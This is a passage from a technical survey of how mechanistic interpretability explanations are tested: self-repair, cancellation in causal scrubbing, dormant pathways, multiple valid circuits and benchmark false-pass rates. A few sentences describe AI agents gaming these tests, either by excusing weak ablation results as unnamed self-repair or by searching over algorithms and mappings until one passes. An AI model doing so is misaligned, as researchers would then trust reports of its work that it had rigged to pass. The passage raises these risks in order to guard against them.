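As the signal weakened, the contributions of 68 of the 81 components followed a sloping line. If the components responded only to damage, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. For 52 of the 68, the slope γ was negative, meaning that they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components oppose the signal all the time and that an ablation merely removes this opposition.

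Their evidence against a sudden switch is good for this task. But they chose the 81 candidates because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may be different among other components. They report that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit also follow the line, all with negative slopes. A component can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured were already adding 0.57 towards the right answer before any ablation.

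The straight line also explains why different ablations produce different amounts of repair. Suppose the main neuron outputs 3 for a true statement and 1 for a false one. On a true statement, replacing its output with the mean, 2, gives λ = 0, and swapping in the value from a false statement gives λ = −1. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −2, well past the false-statement value. If a later neuron has a slope of −0.5, its contribution rises by 0.5 with the mean and by 1.0 with the swap. With zero it could rise by up to 1.5, although Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond λ = −1.

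Self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one name mover head grew steadily as the researchers fine-tuned the model on the indirect-object task. Testers should therefore measure self-repair again after fine-tuning.

### Effects on each test

Self-repair makes necessity tests too strict for explanations that list only the main components. Interchange interventions on a single component are too strict for the same reason. If the tester patches one name mover so that it copies a different name, the other name movers and the backups may still produce the original name. The explanation then fails the test even if it describes the patched head correctly.

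Sufficiency tests, by contrast, can pass an incomplete circuit, as they did with the OR network. In the first example, a circuit that contains everything except the backups has a logit difference of 3.2, which is 91% of the network's, so it would pass a 90% threshold. The completeness criterion detects the missing backups because, when the head is removed from both, the circuit's logit difference is 1.2 and the network's is 2.9.

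The sufficiency test blocks some repair because it ablates any backups outside the circuit, but components inside the circuit can still respond and hide an omission. Suppose an explainer lists the suppressor but leaves out a name mover that adds 1.0. When the test ablates that name mover, the suppressor removes 0.7 less, so the circuit's score falls by only 0.3. Normalisation can also respond unless the tester fixes its scale.

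Rushing and Nanda suggest that a circuit search can still find the most important components despite self-repair. The search only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so those few should stand out even when the network repairs much of the damage. The search is most likely to misclassify components near the cut-off and those whose loss the network repairs completely.

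### Ways around self-repair

Measuring the direct effect gives 2.0 for the head in the example, whatever the backups do. But it only works for components that write the answer themselves. The heads that detect the repeated name act through later heads, so they have almost no direct effect, although the circuit depends on them. McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinchilla, where ablating early layers did a lot of damage that their direct effects didn't show. Direct effects also count output that a suppressor later removes, so they can overstate what a head adds to the final answer.

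Freezing the later components at their normal outputs stops them from compensating. Gupta and colleagues did this on 2,000 new prompts, after choosing ablations that removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 in each model:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
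| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the ablation slightly improved the score until the researchers froze the later heads. Most of the loss appeared only when they froze the suppressors as well. But in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, with both groups frozen, the score fell by about twice the contribution removed. The frozen heads kept producing outputs suited to a signal that was no longer there, and components after them reacted to this mismatch, so the result no longer cleanly measures what the ablated heads do. Freezing everything instead leaves only the direct effect.

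A milder option is to freeze only the normalisation scale. This is easy and doesn't hold any head or MLP layer at an outdated value, but it leaves the other sources of repair in place. When Gong and colleagues froze the scale in GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of the importance they had gained from the loss of the name movers. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation, since it changes the size of the residual stream most.

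### Ablating groups and cutting single routes

In the example, ablating the head and its backups together causes a drop of 2.3, while ablating them separately causes drops of 0.6 and 0.3. A joint drop much larger than the sum of the separate drops is good evidence that the parts compensate for one another. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that the joint drop was 1.9 times the sum. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a starker contrast in transformers trained to sort: removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, and removing them all lowered it by 43.8%. The paper describes this as a fourteenfold difference, but that compares the whole group with a single component. The ratio to the sum of the separate drops would be smaller.

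The tester has to know which components to group. To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much damage ablating each head does before and after they remove the main heads, then rank the heads by the increase. In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the method was detecting more than general disruption.

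The evidence from other settings is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve cases, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On induction circuits in eight other models, adding heads selected by the ranking always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

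Gupta and colleagues needed one head to cover 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 34 in the largest. Removing that many heads could break the behaviour for unrelated reasons, so the tester also needs to ablate random groups of the same size and check the effect on unrelated text. The loss from ablating a group together also doesn't show how much each head contributes.

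Path patching on the direct route to the logits measures the direct effect, so it too misses the effects that early heads have through later components. Path patching on a route to one later head can test a claim about how the repair starts. Gupta and colleagues removed the main heads' output only from what certain backups read. The backups' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly, although it had risen after a full ablation. These backups were therefore responding to changes in other components, not just to the missing signal. However, each patch covers only the chosen routes, so a tester who takes the routes from the explanation won't find any that it omits.

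### Whether backups belong in the explanation

Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their 26-head circuit, and Gong and colleagues argue that an explanation has to cover what happens when the main components fail. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that normally produces it or the one that produces it after an ablation.

The word "backup" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names on ordinary text, without any ablation. They suggest that each layer may refine a running prediction, so that a later head does a job only if an earlier one hasn't. In support of this, the backups begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The idea doesn't fit every component, since other components don't seem to compensate when induction heads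 or heads that attend to the previous token are ablated.

What an explanation should include depends on its purpose. An account of how the intact network chooses "Mary" has to include the suppressors, which affect the answer on every run, but it can leave out a head that contributes almost nothing on those prompts. An explanation meant to predict the effects of removing or editing part of the network also has to include the backups. An AI system that names different backups from the published ones isn't necessarily wrong, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different components that did the same job.

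If an ablation does little damage, an AI agent can always use self-repair as an excuse and say that some other component compensated. Nobody can test that claim until the agent names the component. The agent should therefore name the backups and predict the results before it runs the next experiment. In the first example, it would predict a loss of 0.6 without the head, 0.3 without the backups and 2.3 without both. If the joint ablation causes a loss of only 0.9, the backups aren't compensating for the head, and the agent has to explain the small effect some other way. Claude took a step toward this in its second test on the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, where it ablated a suspected backup together with the two main heads.

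## How wrong explanations pass

Self-repair often makes a test reject a correct explanation. Accepting a wrong explanation is a more serious error for a reader who relies on the test, because the wrong explanation then comes with evidence in its favour. Wrong explanations pass the sufficiency test easily because its result doesn't depend on the roles an explainer assigns to the components. They can also pass causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, even when the tester runs both correctly.

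### Errors that cancel

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried causal scrubbing on small computations they had written themselves, so they knew the right explanation of each. The scores were often sensible. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers wrote 24 explanations, one for each possible order. The correct explanation had a loss of 0, and random labels had a loss of 68.2. Exchanging the first two digits correctly made no difference, and the loss was higher for explanations that got more steps wrong.

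They then found wrong explanations with perfect scores. In the simplest case, the input is two bits, and the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match (a function called XOR). The network just outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. The explanation says that it outputs the second bit. Under this explanation the first bit is irrelevant, so the program replaces it at random:

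| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Network's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing changes the error on every input, but the average stays the same, so the explanation passes.

This network does no better than guessing, which makes the example a little unfair. In another example, the input is a list of digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the sum. The network adds everything correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The explanation says that the last number is irrelevant. A quarter of the time, scrubbing replaces a 1 with a −1, which happens to correct the output. Another quarter of the time, it replaces a −1 with a 1 and the error rises to 4. Otherwise nothing changes, so the average error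 is

¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 2.

Random labels would give an error of 6, so this network has learned something. An explanation that leaves out one of the network's inputs still recovers 100% of its performance.

Cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve on an error of zero. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise particular caution with models that do badly on the task. Language models always have some loss on ordinary text, so some errors can usually cancel.

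As with the logit difference, comparing the two networks on each input before averaging reveals the cancellation. In the second example, the error changes by 2 on half of the runs, so the average size of the change is 1. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether a test should always compare the networks this way. One wanted to compare the outputs directly, because two networks can have the same loss and behave very differently. Another replied that some of a network's behaviour is random interference that doesn't affect its average performance, and that an explanation of why the network does well shouldn't have to reproduce it. The first answered that a part with no effect on one dataset may be crucial on another. Comparing averages is enough for an explanation that is only meant to show why the loss is low. But an AI-written explanation is usually meant to show how the network computes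 its outputs, so a test of it should compare the networks on each input.

### Omissions that raise the score

Redwood Research describes two ways that omitting something can improve a scrubbing score. In one, a network uses a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, those components only hurt performance. Suppose the rule adds 3.0 to the logit difference, the suppressors subtract 1.0, and a third mechanism adds 1.0. The total is 3.0, so an explanation that mentions only the rule scores 100% despite omitting the other two. The naïve indirect-object circuit, which scored better on faithfulness than the 26-head circuit, also left out the heads that push against the right answer. A tester can expose such omissions by restoring the missing parts one at a time. Restoring only the suppressors lowers the logit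 difference to 2.0, and restoring only the third mechanism raises it to 4.0.

The other case involves noise. If two components *A* and *B* both add unwanted noise to the output, the variance of their sum is

Var(*A* + *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) + 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

Drawing *A* and *B* from separate inputs removes the covariance term from the variance of *A* + *B*. If *A* and *B* are always equal, and are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the variance is 4 in the ordinary network and 2 after scrubbing. The scrubbed network then performs better than the ordinary one, and this gain can hide the harm done by a mistake elsewhere in the explanation. Correlated noise like this can arise when a component represents several unrelated things that interfere with one another. The tester can check for it by drawing both values from the same input and seeing whether the score gets worse.

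An explanation can even supply answers that the network doesn't have. Suppose a network is asked for the value of a bit that it can't work out. In easy mode, it gets 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard mode, it gets 10 or loses 20. In either mode, it can answer "I don't know" for 0 points. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode, which averages 0.5 points, and answer "I don't know" in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, this strategy averages 0.25 points overall.

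An explainer describes easy mode correctly but claims that the network gives the right answer in hard mode. When the right answer to a hard input is 1, causal scrubbing may replace that input with any input for which the explanation gives a 1. Half of those are easy inputs on which the network happened to guess 1. The scrubbed network therefore answers correctly half the time in hard mode and never answers wrongly, so it scores 5 points on average there. Its average in easy mode falls to 0.25, because half of its guesses become "I don't know", but its overall average rises to 2.6. A tester who counts any large change as a failure would catch this error, but a smaller gain of the same kind could offset the damage from other errors and leave the score looking perfect. Comparing the explanation's predicted output with the network's real output would reveal the mistake, since the network never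 answers in hard mode.

### An adversary that adds detail

As a general defence against these cases, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes its score the most. The adversary can only add claims that something else matters, and the program then makes only the replacements that both the original explanation and the additions allow. If the original explanation is complete, the additions don't change the score, because the replacements they rule out were harmless.

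In the two-bit network, for example, the explanation is that only the second bit matters, and the adversary adds that the first bit also matters when the second is 0. The program can then no longer exchange 00 and 10, so the network's error on those inputs returns to 0. It can still exchange 01 and 11, where the average error stays at 0.5. The overall error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which shows that the original explanation left out something that matters. Adding the same detail to the correct explanation would change nothing, because the program can never replace the first bit under that explanation.

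A commenter on Scheurer and colleagues' post pointed out that an explanation implies that many different sets of replacements are harmless, so a tester could choose the set that makes the explanation look worst instead of making every replacement at once. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would avoid cancellation, but replied that the worst case is probably less informative about how wrong an explanation is.

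That is a drawback, because no explanation of a trained language model is complete, and a determined adversary will always find something to add. The tester would have to decide in advance how large a change in the score to tolerate. An adversary that tries thousands of additions on a small dataset will also find some that change the score by chance, so the tester should confirm the best one on new inputs. The adversary may also want to divide the network into parts differently from the explainer, and there is no general method for combining two explanations that divide it differently. Redwood Research accepts that its test can't be final, and compares explanations to arguments that a later argument may overturn, rather than to mathematical proofs.

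### Descriptions that agree on every test input

Suppose an AI system writes that a component sorts a list using quicksort. If the explanation treats the whole component as a single node, causal scrubbing tests only whether the component sorts the list, not whether it uses quicksort. Mergesort, another sorting method, produces the same sorted lists, so causal scrubbing would make the same replacements for either explanation.

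Scheurer and colleagues confirmed that a wrong description can pass, using a network that compares two digits from 1 to 9. A description of a different calculation that always gave the same answer had a loss of 0, just like the correct description. A wrong description only needs to match the correct one's answers on the test inputs. For example, checking whether *a* is greater than *b* gives the same result as checking whether 1/*a* is less than 1/*b* if both numbers are positive, but not if they are 2 and −3. They therefore warn that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

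The remedy is to give each step of the claimed method its own node and match that node to a part of the network. An explanation that did this for quicksort should fail on a network that uses mergesort. If an AI system names a method without saying where in the network each step happens, this test can't check its explanation.

A similar problem arises when two properties always occur together. Redwood Research notes that causal scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other, and that it hardly penalises confusing them when the properties only tend to occur together. The tester needs prompts that separate the two properties, like the one about Peter and John for the indirect-object circuit.

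### Many explanations of one small network

Each of these cases has one wrong explanation beside a right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a network would pass if someone tried them all. Trying them all is possible only for tiny networks, so they trained one to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

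They searched in two directions. First, they started from the network and ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then searched for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

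They also tried starting from an algorithm. They wrote down two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and looked for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps, counting a place only if its interchange intervention accuracy was perfect. Both algorithms passed, with 159 successful placements between them. A tester who had tried only one would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to suspect that the other would do equally well.

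The reason for such large numbers is easier to see in another of their XOR networks, where one circuit has 24 interpretations. Two of these agree about all four hidden neurons in the circuit and differ only about the output neuron, which reads the two neurons in the second hidden layer. Under one interpretation it reverses the first of these and ignores the other. Under the other interpretation it outputs 1 only if the second is 1 and the first is 0:

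| Input to the network | First neuron | Second neuron | Output if it reverses the first | Output if it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two interpretations disagree only when both neurons are 0, and no input produces that combination. A tester could create it by taking the first neuron's value from a run on 01 and the second's from a run on 11. At least one interpretation would then predict the wrong output. But one could argue that the two are equally good accounts of what the network does on real inputs.

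Other interpretations of this circuit differ because of the rules for writing them. Each neuron in its first hidden layer has three levels of activity, one for each possible number of 1s in the input, but Méloux and colleagues allow only two values per neuron. If the cut-off between 0 and 1 is below the middle level, the neuron looks like a gate that singles out 11, and if it is above, the neuron looks like a gate that singles out 00. The paper counts these as different interpretations, although "the neuron counts the 1s" would cover both. Some of the 24 are therefore partial descriptions of the same fact, and the same is probably true of many of the 45,500.

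The problem gets worse as networks grow. Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of networks trained on various logic gates from two neurons to five. Among networks with at least one valid result, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The true counts are higher, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits and didn't consider gates spread over several neurons. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the counts until there were about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

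Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its final layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could combine with each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. These are simple networks doing simple tasks, though. A language model has far more components that could support a second explanation, but it also uses the same components for thousands of tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that the problem may not carry over. They argue that anyone who thinks it disappears in larger models should show why.

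Choosing the simplest or smallest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Searching until something fits

The researchers could count these placements because the network had only a few neurons. In a language model, a variable may lie along a direction that combines many neurons, and researchers have to find that direction before they can test it. Distributed alignment search finds it by gradient descent, adjusting the direction until swapping values along it changes the output as the explanation predicts. This can keep the test from rejecting a correct explanation of a network like the one that stores its two inputs at a rotation, but the search accepts any direction that produces the right output, for whatever reason.

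Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warn that such a direction may work through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but doesn't do so on real inputs. Here is a small network with that weakness. For an input *x*, its hidden values are

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*,

and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. Nothing reads *h*₁, and *h*₂ is always 0, so *x* reaches the output only through *h*₃.

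Suppose the search picks the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ increase together. The base input is 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is therefore 1 in the base and 5 in the source. To make the base sum 5 along this direction, the tester raises both values by 2, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. This works for any pair of inputs, so the direction has an interchange accuracy of 100%, even though the intervention never changes *h*₃.

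The tester can catch this by swapping in the source value of each part of the direction separately. Swapping *h*₁ does nothing because no later part of the network uses it, and swapping *h*₂ does nothing because its source value is also 0. Swapping *h*₃ changes the output to 5. Another warning sign, as in Grant and colleagues' example, is that the intervention set *h*₂ to 2, a value it never has on a real input.

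Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of its arguments was that an explanation found by distributed alignment search is still useful in practice because people can use it to predict and control the network. This is true of the small network, where moving along the chosen direction gives complete control of the output. But setting *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero changes nothing, although someone who concluded that *x* normally travels along that direction would expect the network to fail without them. The argument therefore supports using the direction to control the network, but not the claim that the computation happens there.

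Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a search that allows any non-linear mapping, not just directions, can match any network to any algorithm. The network's internal state usually differs from one input to the next, so a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from that state, then run the claimed algorithm itself to fill in the values of the algorithm's variables. When the tester swaps one of those values, the mapping finds an internal state that makes the network give the predicted output. The test then passes because of the mapping, whatever the network does. In one of their experiments, language models with random, untrained weights reached perfect interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task.

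An interchange score means little unless the reader knows what kind of mapping the tester allowed, because a flexible enough mapping can learn to run the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't. Restricting the search to straight directions prevents this, but the tester has to justify the restriction, because a network might store some variables in a more complicated form. Testing on new inputs catches a mapping that has only memorised its training data, but not one that has learned to run the algorithm. To catch that, the tester can fit an equally flexible mapping to an untrained network and see whether it scores as well. If an AI system chooses the algorithm, the location and the type of mapping, it can vary all three until it finds a combination that passes, so the reader needs to know how many it tried.

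### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that several explanations can pass. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. On this view, having several explanations is no more troubling than having several maps of the same city. They also point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions.

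The comparison with physics works only for explanations that always make the same predictions. The two interpretations of the XOR circuit come close, because they differ only in a state that no input produces. The comparison fails for the two accounts of the small network with a dormant pathway, because they predict different results when someone removes *h*₃. When two explanations predict different results for an experiment that someone can run, the pragmatic position gives a good reason to run it, since one of them will be a worse guide to the network. The intended use also matters, because someone who uses an explanation to edit a network, or to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, relies on predictions that the original test may never have checked.

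Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, take a stricter view, using the idea of identification from economics. A result identifies a mechanism if, under stated assumptions, no other mechanism could have produced it. They summarize this view as "validation is not identification". For example, a high patching score shows that an intervention had an effect. It shows that the effect came through the claimed circuit only if patching didn't activate some other pathway, which the score doesn't test.

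Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

- say in the abstract that the claim is causal
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the mechanism
- list the assumptions behind it
- test at least one of them, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

For the indirect-object circuit, they list three assumptions: that the circuit contains every pathway the behaviour uses, that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion tests something close to the first assumption, and the circuit failed the hardest version of that test. The failure would have been easier to interpret if their paper had listed completeness as an assumption of its main claim.

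The evidence that the field neglects such assumptions is weaker than the argument for stating them. Lin and Liu chose ten papers themselves, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six partially discussed them. Five used a validation score as causal support without separately stating their assumptions, and three partly did so. Two coders then assessed another 30 papers and judged that between 19 and 26 did this, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. Those coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers has a section on identification assumptions, but an abstract isn't enough to establish that.

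To the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, they reply that authors can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. They concede that the lists could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that come with a real test. Boilerplate is a particular risk for AI-written explanations, because a language model can produce a plausible list of assumptions for any claim. A list is useful only if it leads to an experiment that could have counted against the explanation.

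### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Some explanations that seem to conflict may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied what such differences mean in real language models. They drew the tokens for their copying task from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control set that followed the tokens' natural frequencies. They then ran the same search algorithm three times for each of the five conditions.

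The searches returned different circuits for rare and common tokens, but almost all of the variation came from the search rather than the type of token, so the difference is not good evidence that the model copies them in different ways. When the researchers repeated the search with new tokens from the same frequency band, they also got different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%.

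The edges that appeared in only one condition were also useful in the others. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their original condition, depending on the model. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that activations from one band also worked in another. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that each search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

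A method that never finds differences would reach the same conclusion, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six models, ablations had already shown that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the same analysis detected the difference.

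In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with more common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The gap didn't appear in the same form on a second task, subject–verb agreement, which supports their explanation. Their study compares edges between whole components, so it could miss differences in how the model processes rare and common tokens at particular positions or in features inside a component.

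Given these results, it is less worrying if an AI system and a human researcher list different edges for the same behaviour. The results don't help when two explanations list the same components but disagree about what they compute, because none of these circuits came with written descriptions to compare. When explanations disagree about edges, the tester can run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. If both keep working, the explainers have probably found two parts of one mechanism, and neither can claim that its list is the only right one.

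## Measuring how often the test itself is wrong

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often the test accepts wrong explanations and rejects correct ones. A tester can estimate both rates on networks whose circuits they already know, by running the test on correct explanations and on deliberately altered versions of them. The share of altered explanations that pass estimates the false-pass rate, and the share of correct ones that fail estimates the false-fail rate.

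Suppose a test passes 95% of correct explanations and 20% of wrong ones. If half of 200 explanations are correct, 95 correct ones and 20 wrong ones pass, so a passed explanation is correct about 83% of the time. In general,

P(correct | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

where *p* is the share of explanations that are correct before testing, *a* is the share of correct ones that pass, and *b* is the false-pass rate.

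The estimate of *b* is uncertain. If 20 of 100 altered explanations pass, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, so the 83% could be from 77% to 88%.

The false-pass rate also depends on which mistakes the tester plants. The sufficiency test never detects a wrong role. Suppose it accepts 10% of explanations that leave out a component. If the tester plants equal numbers of both mistakes, the false-pass rate is 55%. If 90% of an AI system's real mistakes are about roles and the rest are omissions, the rate in practice is 91%. Testers should therefore plant mistakes that AI systems actually make, and report a rate for each kind. The wrong descriptions that Khan and colleagues collected from their agents would be a good source, because the correct description of each component is available.

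### Tracr and InterpBench

Tracr, the compiler that produced the fraction model, takes programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Operations on single positions become MLP layers, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads. Tracr works out which values each variable can take, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, arranges the parts into layers and fills in the weights. The fraction model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the mark for "x" and one holds the running fraction.

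Compiling a program into a network makes the circuit certain but the network unrealistic. Most of its weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction model worked just as well with six dimensions. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the compiled version (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). It had apparently started storing each number's target position as a single quantity, while the compiled model used a separate dimension for each position. The original program therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed model worked.

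Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead train networks to follow a known program. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified indirect-object circuit. Training penalises a network in three cases:

- It gives the wrong answer when nobody intervenes.
- An interchange intervention on a circuit component produces a different output from the same intervention on the program.
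- Replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit changes the output.

The third penalty was necessary because, without it, networks could pass the interchange interventions perfectly while components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Someone who ran interchange tests only on the circuit's own components would accept the false claim that no other components affect the output.

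The trained networks look much more like ordinary ones than the compiled models do. For the fraction task, the KL divergence between the distributions of some of the trained network's weights and those of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown either method to be better. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, a simple gradient-based method, but did not differ significantly from a refined version of it.

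Part of this ranking may come from the benchmark. The researchers noticed that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention check. Small gradients put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Compiled models would have been misleading in another way, because ACDC usually found circuits more easily in them than in the trained networks.

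### Correct circuits that fail

To check the benchmark, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues replaced everything outside each network's correct circuit with its average value and measured the network's accuracy. They set no pass mark, but 9 of the 16 correct circuits would fail at a mark of 90%. With zeros in place of the averages, 10 would fail.

The fraction model did worst. With all the components outside the circuit replaced by their averages, its accuracy was 0% when an output had to be within 0.05 of the right one. Accuracy rose to 29% with a tolerance of 0.1 and 84% with 0.25, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Yet averaging any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of the outputs. The researchers suggest that ablating many components at once pushes the network into states it never normally reaches. Training had only replaced these components one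 at a time, so the network was never trained to work with all of them replaced at once.

For the 69 networks they added later, the researchers replaced random groups of components outside the circuit together during training, partly to discourage backups. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these networks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using resampling instead of averages. With only the correct circuit left intact, each network gave the same answer as before at least 97% of the time, so all ten would pass a 90% threshold. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the training and how much from the replacement values. Geng and colleagues also chose circuits that had already passed a check on their conversion to connections.

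Failing correct explanations also makes a pass less trustworthy. If half of all explanations are correct, and a test passes 7 of 16 correct ones (44%) and 20% of wrong ones, then 69% of the explanations that pass are correct. Loosening the pass mark would let through more correct explanations but also more wrong ones, so the tester has to measure both rates at the same mark.

### Deliberately altered circuits

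Geng and colleagues also deliberately altered the ten *InterpBench* circuits and four published ones, removing between one part and 75% of the parts of each and adding the same number from elsewhere in the network. They scored faithfulness on one set of prompts using KL divergence. On another set, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network (or, for the task about years, a valid answer).

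The two scores sometimes disagreed about which circuit was better. For comparisons between an original circuit and an altered one, this is how often the circuit with the worse answers had the better faithfulness score:

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Years | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Python documentation | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| Acronyms | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
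| *InterpBench* tasks (lowest to highest) | 0–9.3% | 0–15.6% | 0–77.2% |

On one *InterpBench* task with zeros, the circuits that wrongly ranked higher matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits ranked below them.

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits and set no pass mark, so these figures aren't false-pass rates. They also used an ablated network to measure which circuit is better, so their measure can't establish which one describes the real mechanism. And they altered lists of parts, not descriptions of what the parts do. The results are still good evidence that a worse circuit can get a higher faithfulness score, and that the risk of this depends on the replacement value.

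Using several metrics helps, but less than it would if their errors were unrelated. When Geng and colleagues compared the altered circuits with one another, KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in about 18% of comparisons on the published tasks. In 22% of those cases, the logit difference and probability difference also ranked it higher. All three metrics came from the same ablated runs, so a run that distorted one could easily distort the others.

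To test whether the replacement values had caused the errors, the researchers took 100 of the wrong rankings among circuits found by search algorithms and restored some of the intact network's activations outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of activations that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They had up to 50 attempts per case, so this shows that the surrounding activations can reverse a ranking, but not that a tester would easily know which ones to restore.

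### Why language models may give different error rates

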